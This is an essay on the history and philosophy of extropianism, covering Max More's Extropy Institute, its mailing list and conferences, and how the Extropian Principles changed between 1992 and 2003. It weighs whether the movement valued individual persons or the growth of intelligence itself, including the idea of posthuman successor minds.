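# Extropianism: perpetual progress, boundless expansion and the place of human beings

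## What extropianism was, and the question it left open

Extropianism was a transhumanist philosophy that the English-born philosopher Max More set out from 1988 on, and the small, mostly Californian movement that formed around it. Transhumanism is the wider view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. In *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 of the movement's founding text, More (1998) described extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism. Extropians wanted open-ended lifespans, greater intelligence, settlements in space and free markets. Many had arranged for a company to freeze their bodies at death, in case the technology came too late for them.

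The name comes from "extropy", a word formed as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. In version 3.0 More defined it as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". The *Transhumanist FAQ*, published by the movement's own Extropy Institute, later called extropy a metaphor for a group of values and denied that anyone could measure it, although More's definition makes it sound measurable. The FAQ also pointed out that entropy can be beneficial, since life on Earth depends on the sun running down as it burns its fuel.

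The Institute credited T. O. Morrow, the pen name of More's friend Tom Bell, with coining the word in January 1988, but it had appeared earlier. *The Principles of Extropy*, the recollections of former Institute director Cordeiro, traces "extropy" to a 1967 volume on cryogenics and a 1978 volume on cybernetics. Diane Duane's Star Trek novel *The Wounded Sky* (1983) also used it, for a possible transhuman destiny of humanity. Bell and More applied the word to a philosophy and then to a magazine.

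### The magazine, the Institute, the list and the conferences

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and read philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. As a student he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, the American company that freezes its members. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, reports that he and Bell began to develop their ideas together there.

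The first issue of *Extropy* came out in August or September 1988 in an edition of fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew several members. Seventeen issues had appeared by 1996. The early issues were a student miscellany. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists pieces on neural networks, psychedelics and love as a contract, along with an essay by More titled "What's Wrong With Death?". Later issues carried work of more lasting interest. Robin Hanson proposed "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed claims. Hal Finney wrote on electronic cash and Nick Szabo on smart contracts, which are agreements carried out automatically by software. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle also contributed. By Goertzel's account, the magazine had several thousand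 subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

Accounts disagree on when More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute. Natasha Vita-More, its last president, gave 1990 in the closing letter, Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), as does Cordeiro. The Institute's FAQ gives 1988, the year the magazine began. But More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, a statement he posted while running the organisation, dated it to 1992 and called it an outgrowth of the journal. The magazine supports his date, since it announced the Institute's launch in its ninth issue, three issues after the one that appeared in 1990. So 1992 is the best date for the formal organisation. The two founders may have begun planning it in 1990, though neither account explains the gap. More later recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students had started the Institute with no money.

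The movement did most of its arguing on the Extropians email list, which began in 1991 according to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a sheet for prospective members. That makes the list older than the formal Institute, and for most purposes it was more important. When McClellan visited, the Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, and the committed members met online, where they posted long tracts every night. He counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list. As the list entered its second decade, the Institute renamed it extropy-chat.

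The Institute also held five conferences, called Extro, which are recorded in its *Conferences & Summits*. Moravec gave the keynote at the first, in Sunnyvale in 1994, on "The Age of Robots". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, followed in Santa Monica in 1995, and Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology, in San Jose in 1997. The 1999 meeting in Berkeley covered life extension and genetic engineering. At the last one, in San Jose in 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a talk titled "The Singularity Is Near".

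Machine intelligence took up more of the programme over the years. A 1997 panel debated whether AI would arrive gradually or in a sudden jump. A 2001 panel on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young regular of the list who later became the best-known advocate of making sure such machines are safe before anyone builds them. The tone had also changed by then. The organisers described the 2001 conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against people who wanted to restrain research, and in 2004 they held a two-week online summit to answer *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President Bush's bioethics council that they considered ultraconservative.

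In May 2006 the board voted unanimously to close the Institute, saying its mission was "essentially completed". Vita-More wrote that the next task was to promote the proactionary principle, More's rule that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must weigh the benefits the restriction would prevent. It is hard to say when a mission of spreading ideas is complete, and an organisation with a few hundred members had plainly not persuaded most of the world. More later defended its record by saying that from the early 1990s people on the list had discussed many ideas that now look prophetic, and that Silicon Valley had since given millions to organisations that grew out of the movement.

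### Who joined, and what they shared

Among the extropians, McClellan found computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, and called them "a science faction". They had a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with the arms reaching for the sky. They took new names. O'Connor had become More, and others were Mark Plus, Simon! D. Levy and Jay Prime Positive. The last of these told McClellan that he hoped to have several bodies, at least one of them female. The extropians also coined words, such as "cryocrastination" for putting off arrangements to be frozen.

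Much of this was playful, and McClellan treated it that way, but some members had rearranged their lives around it. Regina Pancake, who built props for science-fiction films, came to the movement through cryonics after a car crash. Romana Machado, a software tester at Apple, shared a house in Sunnyvale with two other extropians to raise one another's productivity. Her web page listed five things anyone could do to fight entropy: look after the mind, look after the body, plan one's finances, learn self-defence and sign a cryonics contract. McClellan came away half persuaded. He noted that researchers in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

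Economics was as much a part of the extropian outlook as biology. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, an early document by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, recommends ten books, including Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children* and two classics of the free-market right, David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. More's answer to pollution was to privatise the air and the oceans, because anybody can dirty them for nothing when nobody owns them, whereas an owner would charge. Goertzel thought the whole movement could be called "libertarian transhumanism" with only slight loss of meaning. He also recalled that Sasha Chislenko, a friend on the mailing list, said, only half joking, that people who could not pay for their air should suffocate.

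The official position was looser than that. In its later FAQ, the Institute ruled out socialist, fascist and theocratic extropians but otherwise left room for argument. Members could favour public money for basic research, a minimal state, or "polycentric law", in which lawmaking itself becomes a market. Eric Watt Forste, who wrote part of the early FAQ, listed disagreeing with at least one other extropian as one of the marks of an extropian.

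### The basic vocabulary

The Institute used *transhuman* to mean a human in transition, someone who already uses technology to extend their capacities and prepares to extend them further. A *posthuman* is a being that came from humans, or that humans made, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. The Institute expected posthumans to be free of ageing and able to reshape their own bodies and emotions, but not to be perfect. They would have more potential for good and for bad than humans, as humans have more than other primates.

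*Cryonics* is the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. The repair was to come from *nanotechnology*, machines built atom by atom and small enough to work inside a cell. Krieger and colleagues argued that freezing mostly leaves large cracks that fit back together like a jigsaw puzzle, so a precise enough machine could mend them. Their case for signing up, taken from Merkle, compares four outcomes. You live if you sign up and cryonics works, and you are dead in the other three. The comparison leaves out the price and the probability of revival, so it settles the matter only for someone who thinks the chance is worth the price. A later editor of the page noted the resemblance to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should bet on God because a believer has everything to gain.

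*Uploading* is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Krieger and colleagues assumed that the connections between neurons hold memory, belief and identity, and therefore that a sufficiently exact working model of them would be the same person. They preferred to replace the neurons one at a time with tiny computers, which would avoid a break in consciousness and leave no duplicate. The uploaded mind might run hundreds or thousands of times faster than a biological one.

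The *Singularity* is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's term for a time when minds greater than human make the future unpredictable to us. The early FAQ guessed that it would begin around 2035, based on a comparison of brains and computers. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each neuron fires at most 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second. A typical chip of 1998 processed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second. For the cost of one engineer, an employer could buy about a hundred computers, which together processed about 2 × 10¹² bits per second, or 1/50,000 of the brain's rate. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, closing that gap takes sixteen doublings, or 32 years. This calculation covers only hardware and gives no reason to think that a machine with a brain's bit rate would also think like a brain.

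*Spontaneous order* is order that arises from many free choices without a planner, as in markets or evolution. More told McClellan that research on complex systems supported his economics, because it pointed to a system that keeps reorganising itself with nobody setting prices centrally. David Krieger extended the idea to culture in the early FAQ, arguing that progress needs both variation and selection, and that a society that refuses to let anything fail will stagnate. This is ordinary market liberalism when applied to companies or theories, but it is less comfortable when applied to kinds of mind, because selection could favour other minds over human ones.

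### Two people who could sign the same text

Suppose two people read the Principles in 1998, one who wants to live for a thousand years and one who wants intelligence to spread until it fills the galaxy. Both can endorse them, and their goals largely support each other. Someone who plans to live that long will want somewhere to go, and a civilisation spreading between the stars could use long-lived inhabitants.

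Imagine that by the year 3000 machines fill the galaxy. They are vastly more intelligent than any human and still improving, but no person lives on. Nobody uploaded their mind, the frozen patients never woke, and none of the machines carries anyone's memories or character. The second reader has what she wanted, but the first has lost everything he cared about, and the machines' achievements don't console him.

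He holds the *person-first view*, that progress matters because of what it does for individual persons. She holds the *growth-first view*, that the growth of intelligence matters in itself, whoever or whatever carries it on. The machines in the example are *successors*, minds that take humanity's place without being the continuation of any person. If they had instead begun as uploaded people, each linked to someone who had once lived on Earth by an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character (philosophers call this *psychological continuity*), he might be as pleased as she is. In a world where everyone lives for ever in comfort but intelligence stops growing, he may be content while she counts it a failure.

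Version 3.0 partly supports each reader. It defines extropy in terms of a "system", which could be a person, a company, a civilisation or a machine, and an extropian as someone who seeks to increase extropy. Read literally, these definitions support the second reader. But More also wrote there that transhumanists favour values "centered on our well being", which supports the first, provided that "our" means people who are alive now or could be.

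Goertzel saw the same split among the movement's leading figures. He quoted a 1993 exchange in which Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what matters in the long run is what is left over. But Max More had written that the ideal extropian would "exude benevolence". Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, so the remark is weak evidence of what Moravec would have defended at length. Still, Goertzel called the contradiction both the movement's core weakness and a primary source of its energy.

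The Institute never ruled on this question. It stated in its later FAQ that extropy did not offer a complete moral system, and it left members to differ about anything beyond perpetual improvement and the use of reason and technology to overcome human limits.

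## How the Principles changed between 1990 and 2003

Max More revised the Principles for more than a decade. Some of his changes made the text appeal more to readers who want to live for a thousand years, and others to readers who want intelligence to fill the galaxy. He explained only a few of the changes.

More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, traced the text to the late 1980s, when he wanted a small set of values for people who would soon be able to use technology to change themselves. Hal Finney (1996), who had joined the Extropians mailing list in August 1991, reread its early messages five years later and noticed that the Principles of that period did not yet include Intelligent Technology or Spontaneous Order. They did include Cooperative Diversity, which he thought expressed much the same idea as Spontaneous Order, perhaps better.

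*The Extropian Principles V. 2.01* (More, 1992), dated 7 August 1992, lists both of the missing principles alongside Boundless Expansion and Self-Transformation. The copy that circulates online breaks off during the fourth principle. The fifth was very likely Dynamic Optimism, since More dated his essay on it to 1990. It was certainly in version 2.5, a year later, when the initials of the five principles spelled BEST DO IT SO, as the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy* records.

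Version 2.6 kept the same five principles. More posted it to the mailing list on 25 July 1996 because the list had just moved to a new server and many newer subscribers might never have read it. His heading dates it to January 1996, but another copy has a 1995 copyright and lists Spontaneous Order third, which breaks the mnemonic. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, a message to the list on 4 September, More (1998) announced a first draft with seven principles and asked for criticism. He wanted a slightly more sober style that kept the original spirit. He finished version 3.0 that autumn. Version 3.11, dated 20 September 2003, corrects only the language and formatting of version 3.1.

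### What each principle asked people to do

Version 3.0 has the fullest set, with seven principles. Under *Perpetual Progress*, More asked readers to treat no limit as fixed, whether on lifespan, intelligence or resources. He expected economic growth to continue and space to supply new energy and materials, and he thought people with much longer lives might show more foresight. But he told readers to conserve whatever works for as long as it works.

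*Self-Transformation* was the most practical of the seven principles. Version 2.6 listed the means: neurochemical enhancers, computers and networks, meditation, visualization, accelerated learning, fuzzy logic, and General Semantics, a system of mental training that warns against confusing words with things. In 1998 More dropped fuzzy logic and General Semantics and added "intelligent agents", meaning software that acts for its user. He also asked extropians to work on their personal relationships, and to influence others only by example and persuasion.

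More distinguished *Practical Optimism*, called Dynamic Optimism until 1998, from faith, by which he meant confidence that God, the State or extraterrestrials will solve our problems. An optimist in his sense has to act rather than wait, and should not whine about what nobody can avoid. The style of this principle did become more sober, but not until 2003. In versions 2.6 and 3.0, the extropian answer to people who say "enough is enough" was "Forward! Upward! Outward!" In version 3.11 it became "let's try again with a fresh approach".

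The *Intelligent Technology* principle was that people should support science, use its results on themselves and welcome innovation without fear, while developing powerful technologies with care. The *Open Society* principle was that they should defend free speech, experiment, the rule of law and voluntary dealings. People could still join strict communities or hierarchical companies, provided they could leave.

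*Self-Direction* was about governing oneself. In More's view, people have many competing desires and must choose among them, and anyone who experiments on his own body or mind must accept the result without blaming others. He described benevolence as a disposition to be helpful, with no obligation to sacrifice one's own interests. Finally, under *Rational Thinking*, extropians were to accept no person, book or principle as a final authority. Feelings could inform them, but More regarded these as unconscious information processing of uncertain accuracy.

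| Subject | 2.01 (1992) | 2.6 (1996) | 3.0 (1998) | 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Boundless Expansion | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Changing oneself | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Attitude to the future | probably Dynamic Optimism | Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Practical Optimism |
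| Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Society | Spontaneous Order | Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society |
| Responsibility for oneself | part of Self-Transformation | part of Self-Transformation | Self-Direction | Self-Direction |
| Reason | part of Self-Transformation | part of Self-Transformation | Rational Thinking | Rational Thinking |

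The increase from five principles to seven added less new material than it might seem, because both new sections reused text from Self-Transformation. The paragraph that opens Rational Thinking in 1998 is almost the same as the one that opened Self-Transformation in 1996, and More moved the passages on personal responsibility from Self-Transformation into Self-Direction. Most of the new writing in these two sections concerns how a person should direct his own life and judge ideas. Two new paragraphs are about relations with other people, one on trade instead of domination and respect for the purposes of others, and the other on benevolence.

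### From boundless expansion to healthy growth

In 1992 the first principle called for more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", and ended with "Expansion into the universe and infinite existence". By version 2.5, More had replaced "personal power" with "effectiveness" and "infinite existence" with "advancing without end".

On 19 August 1996, More told the list that the next version might have only four principles, because the programmer Peter Voss had argued that most people cannot remember more than four or five. Later that day he announced a new name and gave the new initials as BIDOITSO, which he thought might sound "intriguingly Japanese". BI stood for Boundless Improvement, and he said he would explain the choice soon.

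People on the list cared a good deal about the initials. T. O. Morrow offered three substitutes for the first principle, each with its own mnemonic, and Russell Whitaker (1996) voted for "limitless improvement" because it gave the mnemonic SO LIBIDO! Forste liked the wording better than the joke, since critics already accused extropians of being sex maniacs. He also thought that the word "boundless" made it too easy for critics to talk of boundless optimism. His favourite was "unlimited progress", which tied the movement to its roots in classical liberalism. He admitted that opponents would bring up the old arguments against Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher who believed that progress was inevitable. Forste wanted extropians to explain that unlimited progress can be possible without being guaranteed.

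More replied on 21 August that he preferred "improvement" but would consider "progress". He and Forste both rejected "evolution", which biologists use without implying that anything gets better. More also confirmed that self-transformation would become part of the first principle. Sunah Cherwin (1996) objected to the whole redesign and thought the existing Principles were good. She wrote that changing the Institute's logo from five arrows to four would make it look like a swastika, and that words beginning with "un" or ending in "less" seemed childishly rebellious.

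Two years later, the first draft of version 3.0 still had Boundless Improvement, which Dan Fabulich (1998) called a good change on 4 September. Nine days later, Fabulich asked "Why Perpetual Progress?" and defended Boundless Improvement, arguing that no debating society would ever resolve that improvement is bad. Max More had evidently switched to Perpetual Progress in between, but he did not explain why in the exchange, just as he had not kept his 1996 promise.

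When the name changed to Perpetual Progress in 1998, More kept the sentence about expanding into the universe and advancing without end, word for word. In 2003 he replaced it with "Growing in healthy directions without bound." He did not define a healthy direction, but the word allows a reader to accept growth in general and reject some particular growth as unhealthy, which the older sentence did not.

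Other phrases also became more cautious. The lifespan that extropians sought was "unlimited" in 1996, "indefinite" in 1998 and "open-ended" in 2003. In 1996 More wrote that the future "will bring" a graduation from Earth, in 1998 that extropians "expect" life to inhabit the cosmos, and in 2003 that life is "likely" to do so. The goals stayed the same, but More became less certain of reaching them. He also specified who would make the progress. The 2003 text refers to overcoming constraints "as individuals, as organizations, and as a species", whereas earlier versions used only "our".

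### Spontaneous order and the argument over markets

Version 2.6 set out the movement's economic views under the principle of Spontaneous Order. More wrote that the free market embodied the principle, though no pure free market yet existed. He thought that society was moving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which independent agents share power and coordinate through trade. In September 1996 he reminded the list that the principle also covered evolution, the organisation of the brain and agoric computing, in which programs bid for a computer's resources.

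Robin Hanson (1996), who proposed idea futures, wrote in July that he had trouble seeing why spontaneous order was central. Finney then pointed out that the idea was so broad that even a government could count as an example, since everything that happens without a miracle is spontaneous in some sense.

More answered on 11 August that governments result from a kind of spontaneous order but are not themselves examples of it, since a spontaneous process can produce things hostile to spontaneous order. He added that the term has meaning only if we restrict its use. Property rights and price signals create order in a market, but he could not name rules that do the same when governments arise from accidents, brutality and false beliefs.

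Sarah Marr, whom More quoted in his reply the next day, asked whether he was now defining spontaneous order by what extropians found desirable. She argued that a spontaneously ordering process can, by definition, produce only a spontaneous order, so something else must have intervened if the outcome is hostile to such order. She also doubted that every spontaneous order suited the extropian ideal. Her first objection is hard to answer. If extropians approve of all unplanned order, they approve of slavery wherever it arose without a planner. Excluding slavery because it is bad reduces the principle to approving of good orders, and extropians then need another principle to identify those.

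Forste (1996) argued that the phrase "spontaneous order" was itself the problem. It came mostly from the economist Friedrich Hayek and was so recent that readers had to know the tradition behind it to understand it.

On 19 August, More dropped the principle of Spontaneous Order, which he said he had thought of removing for well over a year. He wrote that the idea confused people, that most could not grasp it without a background in theory, and that it might suggest extropians like all spontaneous orders and all their results. Self-Ownership would replace it.

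A member called Hara Ra regretted the loss of spontaneous order, his favourite principle, in a message quoted by Jeff Dee (1996). Dee, a newcomer, had expected the phrase to refer to complexity theory but found that extropians mostly used it for a kind of society. James Daugherty (1996) objected that violence and coercion by the state also seemed spontaneous, and independently proposed self-ownership, the basis of the economist Murray Rothbard's libertarianism. More told Daugherty that he was "spot on" and listed what the new principle would contain, including personal responsibility, self-esteem and respect for others. It would also cover free markets and spontaneous order, as forms of voluntary relationship.

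The matter remained unsettled, because the draft of September 1998 contained both Spontaneous Order and Self-Ownership. The list's joking initials for the draft, BIST DO IT SO SORT, fit a set of seven principles in which the two stand side by side. Fabulich complained that the section on spontaneous order affirmed capitalism much more strongly than version 2.6 had. He supported markets but could imagine another decentralized system that worked better, and he thought principles should be things that one could not foresee abandoning.

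More defended the passage on 10 September. He disliked the word "capitalism", which he said opponents of markets had invented and which could cover even a fascist economy. He wrote that explicit support for markets was one of the things that set extropianism apart from other brands of transhumanism, and that he did not want to lose it.

Fabulich replied the same day that markets were one technology among others, and that the draft discussed no other technology at such length. He quoted an earlier extropian statement that the label required no checklist of beliefs about particular inventions. If someone who doubted that a certain kind of electronics would work could still be an extropian, he argued, so could someone who thought that a moneyless system would work better than the market. He wrote that extropy was "not simply the libertarian branch of the transhumanist movement".

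Two days later More tried to defend the passage by defining "market" more broadly. He wrote that future markets might not use money and might replace banks and corporations. He would revise the Principles if a centralized system ever proved better, which he doubted. Fabulich thought this stretched the word too far, because markets are only one kind of decentralized system. His counterexample was the "neuronomy" of another member, J. Maxwell Legg, in which a neural network would allocate goods without money.

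Within a month More had changed his mind. On 11 October he told Legg that he still believed markets of some kind were usually the best way to organise things, and probably would be for a long time, but he no longer wanted to make that belief essential. He said a moneyless system would be compatible with the Principles if somebody could make it work. He still ruled out any central authority that forbids experiment, and gave "Stalinist transhumanism" as his example. He was therefore replacing Spontaneous Order with a principle called Open Society, and would no longer describe markets as fundamental. He asked Legg in particular for comments. By 21 October More had posted a nearly final version that included the new principle. In the finished text he thanked Fabulich, Voss and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

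This change is the best documented, and the record includes More's reasons for it. The new section still leans towards the market, favouring "bargaining over battling" and exchange over compulsion, but More wrote there that extropians are not committed to any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. He made the same adjustment elsewhere. The 1996 text credited "the market price system" with encouraging conservation, while the 1998 text credits "an effective economic system", and "market-mediated" environmentalism became "non-coercive".

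More also renamed Self-Ownership to Self-Direction. Fabulich had said that the concept of ownership was political, and More conceded most of the point. He had meant ownership as in the advice to "own your emotions", not as a property right. He considered Personal Autonomy but worried that philosophers had given the word autonomy associations he did not want.

### What extropy was supposed to be

In 1996 More defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". Lyle Burkhead asked on the list what units it was measured in and whether the definition meant anything. More answered on 27 July that people could learn from it what extropy was, and thus what it was not. He wrote that he was torn between brevity and informativeness, and that he always expanded on the idea when he explained it aloud.

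The 1998 definition no longer mentions a measure, though "the extent of a system's intelligence" and its other terms still seem to raise Burkhead's question. In it, More kept intelligence, information and vitality, dropped energy, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, and added order and the capacity for improvement.

More removed "experience" from other parts of the Principles as well as from the definition. The 1996 text had promised to remove constraints on lifespan, intelligence, vitality, freedom and experience, and its conclusion had promised that posthumans would generate more of everything in the definition, including experience. In the 1998 text the list of constraints ends at freedom, and the conclusion is entirely new. More gave no reason in the September and October messages, and the deletion may mean nothing. But under the new definition, a machine that felt nothing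 could have every listed quality, which suits the growth-first view.

The old conclusion had also described posthumans as "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity". This was where the text had said most plainly that posthumans would be persons. The version usually taken as the movement's founding statement omits it, so the person-first view also lost some support there.

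In 2003 Max More changed the definition of extropy again. He limited it to "living or organizational" systems, specified that their order be "functional", added the drive to improve alongside the capacity, and dropped information. He also replaced the definitions of "extropians" and "extropianism" in the opening lines with one of "extropic", an adjective for actions, qualities or outcomes that embody or further extropy.

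In a note under the new definition, More explained that extropy was no real entity or force, "only a metaphor representing all that contributes to our flourishing". This is close to the person-first view, though how close depends on whom "our" includes. More added that "we" meant no group, only anyone who agrees with what they are reading, so the flourishing is that of sympathetic readers, who are people. A growth-first reader might reply that agreement does not require a human brain, and that the definition a few lines above still applies to organizations. More did not say whether the metaphor or the definition should take precedence if they conflict.

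### Technology, machines and the human stage

In 1996 More wrote that people would evolve together with the products of their minds, "finally merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". In 1998 he changed the phrase to "finally integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves", and he kept that wording in 2003. The 1996 wording allows either people or technology to end up as the smaller part of the whole. In the later wording, people remain and the technology becomes part of them. The messages about the redraft do not mention the change.

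They do contain one joke that bears on it. Fabulich had suggested that a new kind of neural network might one day make ownership obsolete, including self-ownership. More answered that the principle might indeed become obsolete "if we are absorbed by a virulent borg", a reference to the cyborg collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs individuals and erases their separate wills. Until then, he thought, it belonged on the list. The joke shows that he had the unattractive kind of merging in mind that month, though it doesn't explain the new phrase.

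Elsewhere in version 3.0, More strengthened both readings. He added the statement that extropians see humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". The 1996 text had described people pushing beyond the merely human stage of evolution. In the 1998 sentence, intelligence develops and humanity is one stage it passes through, which strongly supports the growth-first view.

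But version 3.0 also has a new paragraph under Intelligent Technology in which More said that extropians favour technologies for their benefits and "do not pursue technological advance for its own sake". Good tools, he wrote, should suit people rather than force people to conform to them. This paragraph supports the person-first view. The two statements don't contradict each other, because one concerns technology and the other intelligence. Somebody could regard every machine as a mere means to the growth of mind. More seems not to have noticed this gap, or at least he did not close it.

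Five years later he weakened the more alarming of the two. The 2003 text omits the sentence about a transitory stage in the development of intelligence. He kept a milder remark, worded more firmly in version 3.0, that humans "as we currently exist can be seen as" a transitional stage between our animal past and a posthuman future. He also kept the point that technologies are means to improving life and moved it to the front of its principle.

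The Singularity appears in only one of the four versions. In 1996 More wrote that accelerating development was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a time when change would be so fast and so great that nobody could foresee life beyond it. The 1998 version has the same sentence about acceleration but omits the Singularity. It also omits uploading and biostasis, the preservation of bodies for later revival. In the new introduction, More wrote that he deliberately specified no particular technologies or conclusions. That policy could explain all three omissions, but he did not connect it with any of them, and he kept a long list of technologies that he expected to transform life, including artificial intelligence.

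In 2003 More removed artificial intelligence from that list, but he still expected intelligent machines. The new list includes intelligent agents, artificial life and "instinctual" computing systems, and he now distinguished three senses of "intelligent technology": technology designed intelligently, technology that has some intelligence of its own, and technology that makes people more intelligent. He also removed neural networks, neural-computer integration and off-planet migration, and he explained none of these cuts.

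## The view that individual people come first

More rewrote the passages on growth and markets several times but left those on individual freedom almost unchanged. The person-first view is based mostly on the passages about freedom and on essays in which he explained what people should do with their freedom.

When Max O'Connor changed his name to Max More, he wanted the new name to remind him of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a political history of the movement from a transhumanist think tank, he meant to become smarter, fitter and healthier. This was an ambition for himself, which he could achieve even if nobody else improved.

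### Owning and directing oneself

More developed the principle of Self-Direction in an essay called "Self-Ownership: A Core Transhuman Virtue". The components he had listed for Daugherty in 1996 included personal responsibility, self-esteem, respect for others, "sovereign rationality", the discipline to set goals and reach them, and the "Trader Principle", Ayn Rand's rule that people should deal with one another by exchanging value for value.

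Most of these are traits that people have to acquire, which is presumably why the title calls self-ownership a virtue. Someone who just goes along with other people's opinions does not own himself in More's sense, even if no law restrains him.

In version 3.0 More applied the idea to technology. New tools would let people choose who they are as well as what they do, and he wrote that extropians decide for themselves how to change "or to stay the same". For More, refusing an enhancement was as much an exercise of self-direction as accepting one. A reader who puts growth first could only tolerate a person who refuses every enhancement as someone a free society has to allow, because that person adds nothing to the growth of intelligence.

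More also rejected coercion, including coercion for the "good of the whole" and coercion meant to protect people from themselves. He argued that compulsion breeds ignorance and that it destroys personal responsibility by weakening the connection between what people choose and what happens to them. A reader who puts growth first can accept the point about ignorance, since free people who experiment will probably discover more. But if that were the only reason, the ban would no longer apply whenever force produced knowledge faster. More stated the ban without exceptions in versions 2.6 and 3.0, so it limits how anyone may pursue extropy, even when breaking it would produce more extropy.

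He was less strict about institutions. In the same version he called law and government means to "happiness and progress" and favoured whichever laws best served an open society. But he still wrote that any improvement of society "must respect the individual".

More traced the term "morphological freedom", meaning the freedom to remake one's body, to his 1993 essay "Technological Self-Transformation". The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg later defended this freedom as a right that extends the right to one's own body, in *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2015), the online text of a talk he first published in 2001. He called the right to life central because no other right means anything without it. On this account, the freedom to become posthuman belongs to living people, so nobody could promote it by killing them.

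More also had to explain why people who own themselves would treat one another well. In the 1993 essay he compared the ideal extropian to Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, the superior human who creates his own values. According to Goertzel, More added that this figure "is not the blond beast and plunderer", Nietzsche's image of the aristocratic predator, and would be kind out of an excess of health and self-confidence. Goertzel found this benevolence "oddly understated" in extropian thought and compared it to libertarians' seldom-discussed promise that wealth will trickle down to the poor.

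That criticism is a little harsh, because version 3.0 has a full paragraph on benevolence. But More's reasons for it are partly selfish. He wrote that a benevolent disposition is more stable and enjoyable than a hostile one, and more likely to make other people behave well in return. This is sensible advice between equals, but it gives a posthuman much less reason to be kind to a human who can do nothing for it. More also wrote that benevolence goes with "an appreciation of the value in other selves". The person-first view needs this reason, because it doesn't depend on any return.

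### The letter to Mother Nature

More's *A Letter to Mother Nature* (2009) is a blog post of a speech he wrote in 1999 and read at the Institute's conference in Berkeley. He thanked nature on behalf of humanity for language, reason and foresight, then complained about ageing, limited memory, poor impulse control, xenophobic urges and the lack of an operating manual. He said nature seemed to have lost interest in human evolution some 100,000 years ago, so he announced seven amendments to the human constitution.

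The first amendment would end ageing and let each person decide how long to live. People would then sharpen their senses, invent new ones, and improve their memory and intelligence. A "metabrain" made of sensors and processors would supplement the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and make them more self-aware and better able to manage their emotions. They would also control their genes, choose the form of their bodies, and change their motives. Under the last amendment, they would integrate technology into themselves and no longer be purely biological.

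All seven amendments are changes to people. None involves building a mind separate from any person, and only the third is mainly about intelligence. More concluded that the amendments would first make us transhuman "as individuals", which would then allow new kinds of relationships, cultures and polities. The speech is only moderate evidence about what he thought of intelligent machines, though, because the conference was about biotechnology, and a speaker there would naturally talk about bodies.

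The first amendment is perhaps the hardest part of extropianism to explain on the growth-first view. Intelligence as a whole loses little when one person dies. Science, for example, has grown for centuries as people died and left their work to others. Long lives may be useful to a civilisation, and More expected them to encourage foresight, but that benefit would hardly persuade anyone to pay to have their own body frozen.

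In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a chapter of a 2013 anthology, More explained why death is bad without appealing to society. He thought it wrong to fear being dead, since death is only the end of experience. But he considered death undesirable because it ends our ability "to experience, to create, to explore, to improve, to live". These are losses to the person who dies, and a more intelligent replacement would not make up for them.

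In that chapter he also described transhumanism as a philosophy of life, comparable to secular humanism or Confucianism. He borrowed the word "eupraxsophy" from the humanist Paul Kurtz, who used it for non-religious outlooks that rely on reason and science and stress living ethically and exuberantly. Such an outlook advises individuals on how to live. In keeping with this, More wrote that many transhumanists since the extropians had based their morality on virtue, or the qualities of a good person, while others had become utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce. Regarding extropy as a set of virtues makes people necessary to it, because a person must have those virtues, whereas a total could be increased by replacing a person with a better machine.

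The philosopher Don Ihde accused transhumanists of worshipping an "Idol of Paradise", a perfect posthuman world. More answered that critics kept confusing continual improvement with its opposite, a state of final perfection in which all change ends. He had coined "extropia" as an alternative to utopia, to name an ever-receding goal, and he expected life after the transhumanist project to include risks, conflicts and struggle.

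If progress never ends, it never reaches a perfect society that could repay the people sacrificed along the way, as revolutionaries who believe in such a society can argue it will. Each generation would have to give itself up for a successor that must do the same. A reader who puts growth first might accept even that, because she sees growth itself as the reward, but she has to accept it for every generation, including the posthuman ones.

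### An argument from better lives

One can assemble an argument for the person-first view from More's writings, though he did not lay it out formally. Progress is good because it widens what a person can be and do, and only persons can judge whether a change is an improvement. Progress that destroys persons therefore defeats its own purpose.

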